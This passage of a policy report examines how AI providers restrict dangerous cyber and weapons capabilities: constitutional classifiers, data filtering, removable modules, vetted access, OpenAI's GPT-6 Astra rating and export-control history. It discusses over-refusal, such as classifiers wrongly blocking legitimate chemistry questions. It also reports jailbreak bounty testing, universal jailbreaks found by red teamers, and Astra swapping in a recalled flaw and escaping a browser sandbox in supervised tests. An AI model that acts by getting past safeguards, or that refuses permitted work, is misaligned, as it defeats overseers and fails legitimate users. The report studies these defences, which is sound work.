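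That week the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which agencies and companies jointly find and repair software flaws. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* reports that one of CNBC's sources expected the programme to turn the White House into a hub that decides which organisations may test or use the newest models. The White House's denial and the sources' claims don't entirely contradict each other, because a company can be legally free to ignore the government's preferences and still think it unwise to do so.

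The administration completed its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. In September a firm missing from the government's list could not look up the criteria, whereas Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from applicants for Red Team Access.

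## Experiments in removing or blocking a single capability

The strongest models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes keep skills that could cause harm, but the providers stop most customers from using those skills. A provider could instead build a model that never learns such a skill, or that learns it in a part the provider can switch off. Anthropic has measured how well blocking works on its commercial models. Most of the detailed published tests of removal use much smaller models, and they usually try to remove skills in biology or medicine.

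### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a set of rules it calls a "constitution", which covers what to allow as well as what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons that forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permits lists of common medicines and explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers translate and reword them to add variety. They then train two classifiers on this text. One checks the customer's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, so it can stop the answer before it is finished.

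Including permitted examples also made the classifiers over 40 per cent more robust, probably because the examples showed the limits of what is permitted.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype by offering prizes of up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a single approach that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that the model without safeguards gave. However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

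The researchers then trained smaller classifiers, this time only for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted topics. The guarded model refused 95 per cent of automatically generated attacks of kinds absent from the training data, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

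The classifiers wrongly blocked chemists much more often than the average over all conversations. The model itself refused 3.6 per cent of harmless chemistry questions from real users, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4 per cent. They also wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge benchmark and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were too limited to classify advanced chemistry accurately.

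### Making the classifiers cheaper

Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computation. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50 per cent more computation. They then put a lighter check in front of it. The lightest was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. An alarm from the probe triggers a check by the full classifier instead of a refusal, so many false alarms are tolerable. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of requests to the full classifier. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 also work in two stages.

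| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The newest system's rate is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. Testers would have found about four at the oldest system's rate, so the newest system is probably more robust. One discovery is too few to tell by how much.

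The reduction in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives it as 87 per cent, measured against the 0.38 per cent refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported. The reduction is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The saving in computation is much larger on any comparison. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1 per cent as much computation as running the model.

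Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Expert testers found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though only with substantial effort. A successful attack may also make the model less useful. The researchers examined two attacks that reduced a Claude model's accuracy on GPQA from 74 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32 per cent in the other.

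Both papers tested only questions about weapons of mass destruction, where even an imperfect classifier may make a novice's project fail. A novice with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, to argue that their classifiers could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. In practice, the steps may not be independent, and an attacker can ask again.

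This argument is weaker for cybersecurity. An attacker may need only one working exploit, and unlike a novice chemist, he can quickly test an answer by running it.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A classifier is no use once someone has downloaded or stolen the weights, so researchers have tried to produce weights that lack the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights). Before training, they removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

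The strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, removing 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models on a multiple-choice benchmark on dual-use biology. Many of its questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a further test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance level on that further test, and they showed no apparent loss of skills outside biology.

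The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This is a good result for open-weight models, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a well-funded group could afford far more.

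A more basic weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use an answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. Someone with an open-weight model could supply such passages, but could also read them without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same weakness could be useful for a hosted model, because the provider could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when serving trusted customers. This would probably work better for facts about pathogens than for exploit writing, which depends more on skill than on information that a model can look up.

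Some large developers also say they filter their training data, but as of August 2025 none had explained precisely what it removed or how it judged the results, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when O'Brien's classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. One remedy is to filter individual tokens, so that a model can still learn from the rest of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are too weak to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so the researchers instead removed medical knowledge while trying to keep knowledge of biology.

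The researchers measured the loss of medical ability by how much computation it took to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For their largest model, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the token-filtered version, and about one thirtieth to match the version trained with whole-document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable decline on tests of biology, other sciences and the humanities. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced the model's ability to predict biology texts less than whole-document filtering did.

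The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that providers want to restrict are much larger. But applying the result to those models means extrapolating a long way from 1.8 billion parameters. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to retraining than a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

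Filtering produces a model that lacks the skill no matter who uses it. To offer the skill to vetted customers, the provider would have to train a second model, which is very expensive for the strongest models. Several researchers have therefore tried to store the sensitive knowledge in a separate part of a single model.

During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. These researchers reserve some parameters for the sensitive subject and steer the adjustments from texts on that subject into them. Setting the reserved parameters to zero then removes most of what the model learned from those texts. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, in which the researchers steered the adjustments for 20 virology-related tokens, deleted the reserved parameters, and then retrained the model on virology. Its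 loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than before on dual-use biology but only 0.032 higher on general web text.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. Restoring its biology to the level of an ordinary model took retraining on 92 million tokens, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data and only 13 million for an unlearned model. The method is therefore about as hard to reverse as filtering. It is also less affected by labelling errors, because unlabelled biology texts tend to update the reserved part as well once it has begun to specialise. For the same damage to neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the method removed more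 biology than filtering did.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 800 million parameters and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch each module on or off when it runs the model, so a bank's security team could have the cybersecurity module and a vaccine laboratory the virology module, while the public would have neither. The model removed and retained skills about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, and covering five combinations took a fifth as much training. Switching on several modules at once did not make the model worse. In further tests with up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off had a greater effect on the removed skills in larger models.

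Removal in these experiments is a matter of degree. In an earlier test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model trained with 61 per cent of the computation. A separate model trained on filtered data did slightly better, at 65 per cent, so switching off the module removed at least as much as filtering did. Both models had still learned a lot about deadline stories from the other stories.

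The same problem is more serious for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the main part of the model learned programming from a large body of code. The test measured how well the model predicted security papers, not whether it could write an exploit. A strong model that understands how programs work and fail might write one without having read a security paper. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a provider can isolate specialist security literature, but much weaker evidence that it can isolate the skill that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5. Removing all the code would make the model useless to programmers, who are among its main customers.

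Roland and colleagues' retraining test was also much easier than O'Brien's, using only about half a million tokens. This matters less for a hosted model, which customers can retrain only if the provider lets them.

### Matching answers to verified users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into categories and letting customers unlock each category by verifying their identity or credentials. In its biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If the model starts an answer in a locked category, the system stops it and tells the customer which verification is missing. Wybitul describes this as a high-level proposal and did not test it.

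His best argument is that legitimate customers lose nothing if a provider asks for verification only when it would otherwise refuse a request, because they can either verify themselves or accept the refusal as before. The safety side of his argument depends on verification keeping out nearly all attackers. He estimates that the identity checks he suggests cost less than $2 per person, but like OpenAI's, they don't reveal a customer's purpose.

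The proposal also works only if harmful knowledge can be divided into pieces that experts can rate separately. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list precursors as well as finished weapons. He concedes, however, that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also requires. Finding software flaws is a clear example, as shown by the earlier case of the hospital and the criminal with the same booking program.

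Wybitul argues that the inconvenience would be small, estimating that only 0.85 per cent of all requests would meet a barrier even if the system locked everything about pathogens. As with the refusal rates for chemistry, an average over all customers is misleading, because a virologist would meet the barrier in most of her work. If her country doesn't issue the right certificate, she might never get past it. Wybitul recommends manual approval for such cases.

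The provider also needs a way to sort the answers. Wybitul suggests classifiers, separate models, or expert modules that switch themselves on when a question requires their knowledge. An attacker who kept an expert module from switching on would also lose its knowledge. Roland and colleagues have since built modules that hold specialist knowledge, but theirs don't switch themselves on when a question needs them. Instead, the provider decides in advance which modules each customer gets. This avoids having to sort the answers, but it denies a module's knowledge to everyone who hasn't been approved, including people with harmless questions.

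### How vetting changes the errors

Even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless requests when very few requests are malicious. Suppose a provider receives one million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are malicious. The classifier detects 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. It blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

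These figures are assumptions, but a 5 per cent error rate is not far from the 3.4 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured on chemistry questions. At the 0.05 per cent rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported, the classifier would block only about 500 legitimate requests. But that rate covers all of a product's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A million requests about software flaws would contain many more borderline cases.

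Suppose the provider vets its customers, and those who pass send 80 per cent of the legitimate requests. The original classifier still screens requests from everyone else. The result depends on how many malicious requests come from vetted accounts, whether through fraud, theft or a dishonest employee.

| Arrangement | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier for everyone | 10 | 49,950 |
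| No classifier for vetted customers, who send 1% of malicious requests | 20 | 9,990 |
| No classifier for vetted customers, who send 10% of malicious requests | 109 | 9,990 |
| Looser classifier for vetted customers, who send 10% of malicious requests | 29 | 13,986 |

The looser classifier in the last row stops 80 per cent of malicious requests and 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. Vetting removes most of the wrongful blocks in every case, but if one malicious request in ten comes from a vetted account, dropping the classifier for vetted accounts lets through about eleven times as many attacks. Keeping a looser classifier for those accounts prevents most of that increase but blocks about 4,000 of their requests. Anthropic does something similar for Defense Access, whereas its classifiers blocked nothing in tests with the Red Team settings.

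The table counts all requests equally, but the consequences of errors differ. When a request is wrongly blocked, the only result may be that a weaker model answers it, while one successful attack can close a hospital. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The provider therefore has to watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier.

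If a removable cybersecurity module worked perfectly, the provider would switch it off for everyone it hadn't vetted. All 199,800 legitimate requests from unvetted accounts would then go to a model without the specialist skill, 20 times as many as the classifier would block. Malicious requests from those accounts couldn't draw on the skill either, but this gains little as long as the classifier works. If vetted customers send 10 per cent of the malicious requests, the number answered falls only from 109 to 100. The module would help much more if attackers learned to defeat the classifier. If detection fell to 50 per cent, the classifier would let through 450 malicious requests from unvetted accounts, but a model with the module switched off would still lack the skill to help with any of them.

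## Withholding by capability tier: GPT-6 Astra and the lead over open models

A provider can also decide what to withhold by measuring how capable the whole model is. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. It released Astra two days later but limited access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group. Such restrictions protect people only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, and open-weight models tend to be only months behind.

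### How OpenAI rates a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model at the High level removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding useful flaws and writing exploits for them.

A model is Critical if it meets at least one of two stricter conditions. Either it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

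OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model it rates High. For a model it rates Critical, it also needs them during development, because the model could do damage from inside the company's systems before release. The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI rates its own models. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

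No test score separates the two levels, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. OpenAI started with benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 V8 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and used two zero-days in the process.

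These benchmarks start from known flaws, but the first Critical condition concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or advice. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's sandbox in a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break out of the sandbox in the official release. It took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

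An outside testing company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's detailed evidence for the first condition therefore comes mainly from one browser and one operating system, and a strict reader of the definition could have left Astra at High. However, such tests show only the minimum a model can do, since a determined user might get more out of it with better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore had good reason to choose the higher rating when the evidence was this close.

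On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

### What the rating restricted

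According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, the first users of GPT-6 Astra were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. The full cyber safeguards applied to the first organisations too. OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, as it had planned in *Path to Astra* (2026).

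Astra's capability tier triggered the restriction, but OpenAI restricted only certain uses of the model. A customer outside the security programme can use Astra to write a contract or debug a website. The safeguards block that customer from running large automated searches for flaws or combining several exploits into one attack.

OpenAI measured how much of two kinds of security work its safeguards allow. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed under the ordinary safeguards and under the looser ones of Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier.

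| Task | Sol, ordinary | Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Although OpenAI had rated Sol as High and Astra as Critical, the ordinary version of each model refuses nearly all of this work and the Blue version does most of it. With the Blue settings, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. Even with those settings, Astra completed only 3.5 per cent of the most advanced requests, which OpenAI reserves for its higher tier, Daybreak Red.

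The rating had a greater effect on who could get the looser settings. In September OpenAI expected to offer them to Blue members once the testers had finished, but by December it required Red approval for Astra. Most Blue members therefore cannot get the access that the Blue column describes for Astra. OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra trained for security work, from selected Red customers to all of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

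Because so many people can use the ordinary version, the restriction depends on its safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and in one set of cyber tests it refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Four outside companies tested the model together with its other safeguards and found no serious jailbreak. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has taken measures against them. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky.

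OpenAI warned before the launch that the checks might slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but that through the API the task stops.

### Google's two-week delay

Google took a simpler approach with Gemini 4 Argon, withholding the entire model from the public for two weeks after announcing it on 30 September. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that the first outside users were selected partners in Google's Fairwind programme for cyber defence. Google vets these organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids reselling or sharing that access.

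Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model products, gave CNBC two reasons for the staged release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. It gave Google more confidence in the model, and it let defenders use a model trained for cyber defence as early as possible. Google also used the time to work on safeguards against misuse in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

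Argon became more widely available on 13 October, the date of Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (2026). Developers and businesses could now pay to use it through the API, and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google also still restricts some access by function. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers some partners exclusive access to separate Gemini models for cybersecurity.

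Withholding a whole model is easier to enforce, because the provider doesn't need a classifier to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. But it also denies the model to lawyers and accountants, whom Google also designed it for, which is a strong reason to keep the delay short. Two weeks may be enough to find weaknesses in the safeguards, but it is very little time for defenders to find flaws in their software, write patches and get users to install them.

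### Matching the model to the defender

Differential access means giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get. A framework published in 2025 distinguishes three approaches. Under "promote access", the provider makes a model widely available and may subsidise or advertise it to defenders. This suits weaker models, especially when open ones can already do the same work. Under "manage access", the provider checks users and controls what each may do. Under "deny by default", meant for the most dangerous capabilities, only a few selected defenders get access. Even then, the aim is to help defenders as well as to keep attackers out.

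The choice also depends on the defender's maturity and importance. Maturity is the ability to use the model well and keep it secure. Importance is how much other organisations or society depend on the defender. A stronger model generally requires a more mature defender. For a fairly dangerous model, a provider might give access to large software suppliers, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure, but not to small businesses or the general public.

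OpenAI uses all three approaches for models built on Astra. It sells the ordinary version widely, manages access to the looser settings, and at first denied GPT-6 Cyber to everyone except a few Red customers. A provider that can block individual functions therefore doesn't have to choose one approach for the whole model.

The two measures of a defender can conflict, because a water utility or small hospital may be very important but have nobody who can run such a model safely. Giving it direct access could create another account for criminals to steal, but refusing it help would leave an essential service exposed. One solution in the framework is for whoever controls the strongest model to test such organisations' defences with simulated attacks and report the weaknesses to them. The hospital then benefits without using the model, but it still needs someone to fix the weaknesses.

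### How long the lead lasts

Vetting no longer stops attackers once they can download an open-weight model with the same skills. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

To see how useful such a lead is, suppose these lags also apply to Astra, counting from its release on 3 September 2026. Suppose the first open model to match it has no lasting safeguards, attackers can afford to run that model, and nobody steals Astra or finds a reliable jailbreak in the meantime. Suppose also that most users take 90 days from the discovery of a flaw to install the patch.

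| | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| An open model matches Astra | 3 January 2027 | 3 April 2027 |
| Length of the lead | 122 days | 212 days |
| Last day to find a flaw and still patch it in time | 5 October 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
| Time remaining for a defender first admitted on 5 November | 59 days | 149 days |

With a four-month lag, patching takes up three quarters of the lead, and defenders have only 32 days to look for flaws. With a seven-month lag, they have 122 days, almost four times as long. Cutting the patching time by a day helps as much as extending the lead by a day. OpenAI and Google can help speed up patching, for example by supplying a tested patch with each report, but they cannot control when somebody else publishes an open model.

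The last row uses the date the first Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber. If the lag is four months, the patch for a flaw they found that day would reach most users in early February, a month after the open model. The comparison is slightly unfair to these customers, because GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most security tasks and may find flaws that an open equivalent of Astra would miss.

The assumption most likely to fail is that open models lag by the same amount on every kind of task. Astra received its rating partly for working alone for a day or more, with up to 64 copies of itself available to help. An open model might match it on short tasks in January but take much longer to match it on long ones like these. But attackers don't need a Critical model to exploit an old flaw that a hospital never patched, so the hospital faces some of the danger well before either date in the table.

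Other closed models may also catch up with Astra sooner than open ones. Irregular found that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated operations. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards, and it scored 67.6 per cent. The test conditions may have differed, so these figures don't show which model is better, but Astra wasn't far ahead on this benchmark. Yet Opus 5.5 isn't on Anthropic's list of models under special rules, which contains only versions of Fable and Mythos. If two companies sell models of similar strength, an attacker will prefer the one with weaker safeguards, however each company rates its own model.

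### Who gains from a head start

The argument for a short head start is strongest for widely used software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, rated high-severity. Mozilla has already released fixes for many of them to millions of users, none of whom needed access to the model. In the Linux kernel, which runs on a large share of the world's servers, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, ETV Bharat reports. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Few organisations could have paid for that work even with full access, so it made sense for one company to do it for everyone.

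Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes early access as an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers have the same tools. The lead over open models can also continue after they match Astra, because OpenAI's selected customers will probably have something stronger by then, as they already did in November.

The argument against giving some organisations a head start is that it goes mostly to those that are already well protected. A large software company has staff who can use the model on the first day. A regional electricity company may have equipment that it can patch only during a planned shutdown, so it needs the longest warning, yet it is among the last to qualify. The industrial-security firm Dragos showed the danger to such companies when it ran OpenAI's more permissive models against a mock power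 plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective equipment.

Patches to common software also don't fix flaws in how an organisation has set up its own network. Its security staff need a capable model, or an outside firm that has one, to find those flaws.

A narrow release is easiest to justify while no open model can do what Astra does, and excluding legitimate defenders achieves less as open models catch up. OpenAI already follows this pattern to some extent by giving Blue members looser settings on its older models. Based on the dates in the table, it would have reason to do the same for Astra between January and April 2027. It could help hospitals and utilities sooner by paying security firms to test their systems, since these organisations need more time to make repairs.

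## Export limits set by a number: computers, encryption and satellite images

OpenAI's staff had to use their judgement to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was "Critical", because no test score could settle it. US export rules have often relied on a number instead, such as a computer's speed, the length of an encryption key or the amount of computation used to train a model. An exporter can check a number without asking anyone. But computers and encryption quickly exceeded their limits as technology improved, and for satellite images the government decided in 2020 to compare each operator with its competitors.

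### Computers

In 1992 American companies needed a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The machines that forecast the weather could also simulate nuclear explosions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that the control was fairly simple at first because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them.

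In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer without a licence to the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan. For the second tier, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, the limit was 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. The government practically banned sales to the fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

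The third-tier limits rose quickly.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers. Officials based these figures mainly on which computers would soon be on sale. They expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The 2002 limit equalled the rating of a popular server with 32 of the new Itanium chips.

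This approach relied on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a restricted capability from sources outside the control. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Export Administration Act of 1979 said that foreign goods had to be comparable in quality and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective. Officials justified the increases by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO found neither term in law or regulation. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO also criticised the Stanford University study behind the 1996 relaxation for lacking evidence that the machines were uncontrollable.

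A 1998 law also required the president to report on the military uses of computers up to each new limit and on how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses up to 28,000 MTOPS, and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. A limit based on military usefulness would have been hard to set anyway. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and the 1996 limit for civilian buyers was already seven times as high.

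GAO's most serious finding was that buyers could exceed the limit by linking many ordinary computers over a network and dividing a calculation among them, because the rules applied to each computer separately. Clusters made of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. The fastest mass-market chip was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so by simple addition about 20 of them would reach that total. Clemson University in South Carolina had built a cluster, and so had a research centre in India, a third-tier country. GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because it could not stop countries of concern from building clusters too.

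A cluster was not a perfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a supplier's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of calculations and move the data by hand. The control may therefore have made weapons designers' work somewhat harder even after they could exceed the limit.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out the time taken to fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Two equally useful computers could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

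Some buyers evaded the rules. After the United States refused several exports to Russia for nuclear-related purposes, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at its weapons centre in Sarov. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre, also in Sarov, only after two years of negotiations. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, allegedly without a licence, and the computer went back to the United States later that year. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections in China.

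Three expert reviews, including GAO's, recommended that the government abandon MTOPS. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls, but the 1998 law obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. Some defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none because it gave companies and officials a common standard.

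From January 2003 the government no longer required a licence to export general-purpose microprocessors, however fast, for civilian use in China or Russia, but it still required one for military use there. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure of a computer's peak speed in trillions of calculations per second. The new measure could rate individual machines better, but buyers could still link several machines that were each below the limit.

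### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. In the mid-1990s, American companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if it used particular encryption methods with 40-bit keys. Stronger products generally stayed on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, and needed the department's approval for export.

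Key length determines exactly how many possible keys there are, but how long it takes to try them all depends on the attacker's equipment. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the director of the FBI asked a senior National Security Agency official how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. The official answered that it would need 7,000 years if the message was encrypted with a 64-bit key.

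The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, built a machine to show that such claims were misleading. The machine attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard with 56-bit keys. An ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips that only tested keys. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives the final cost as well under $250,000.

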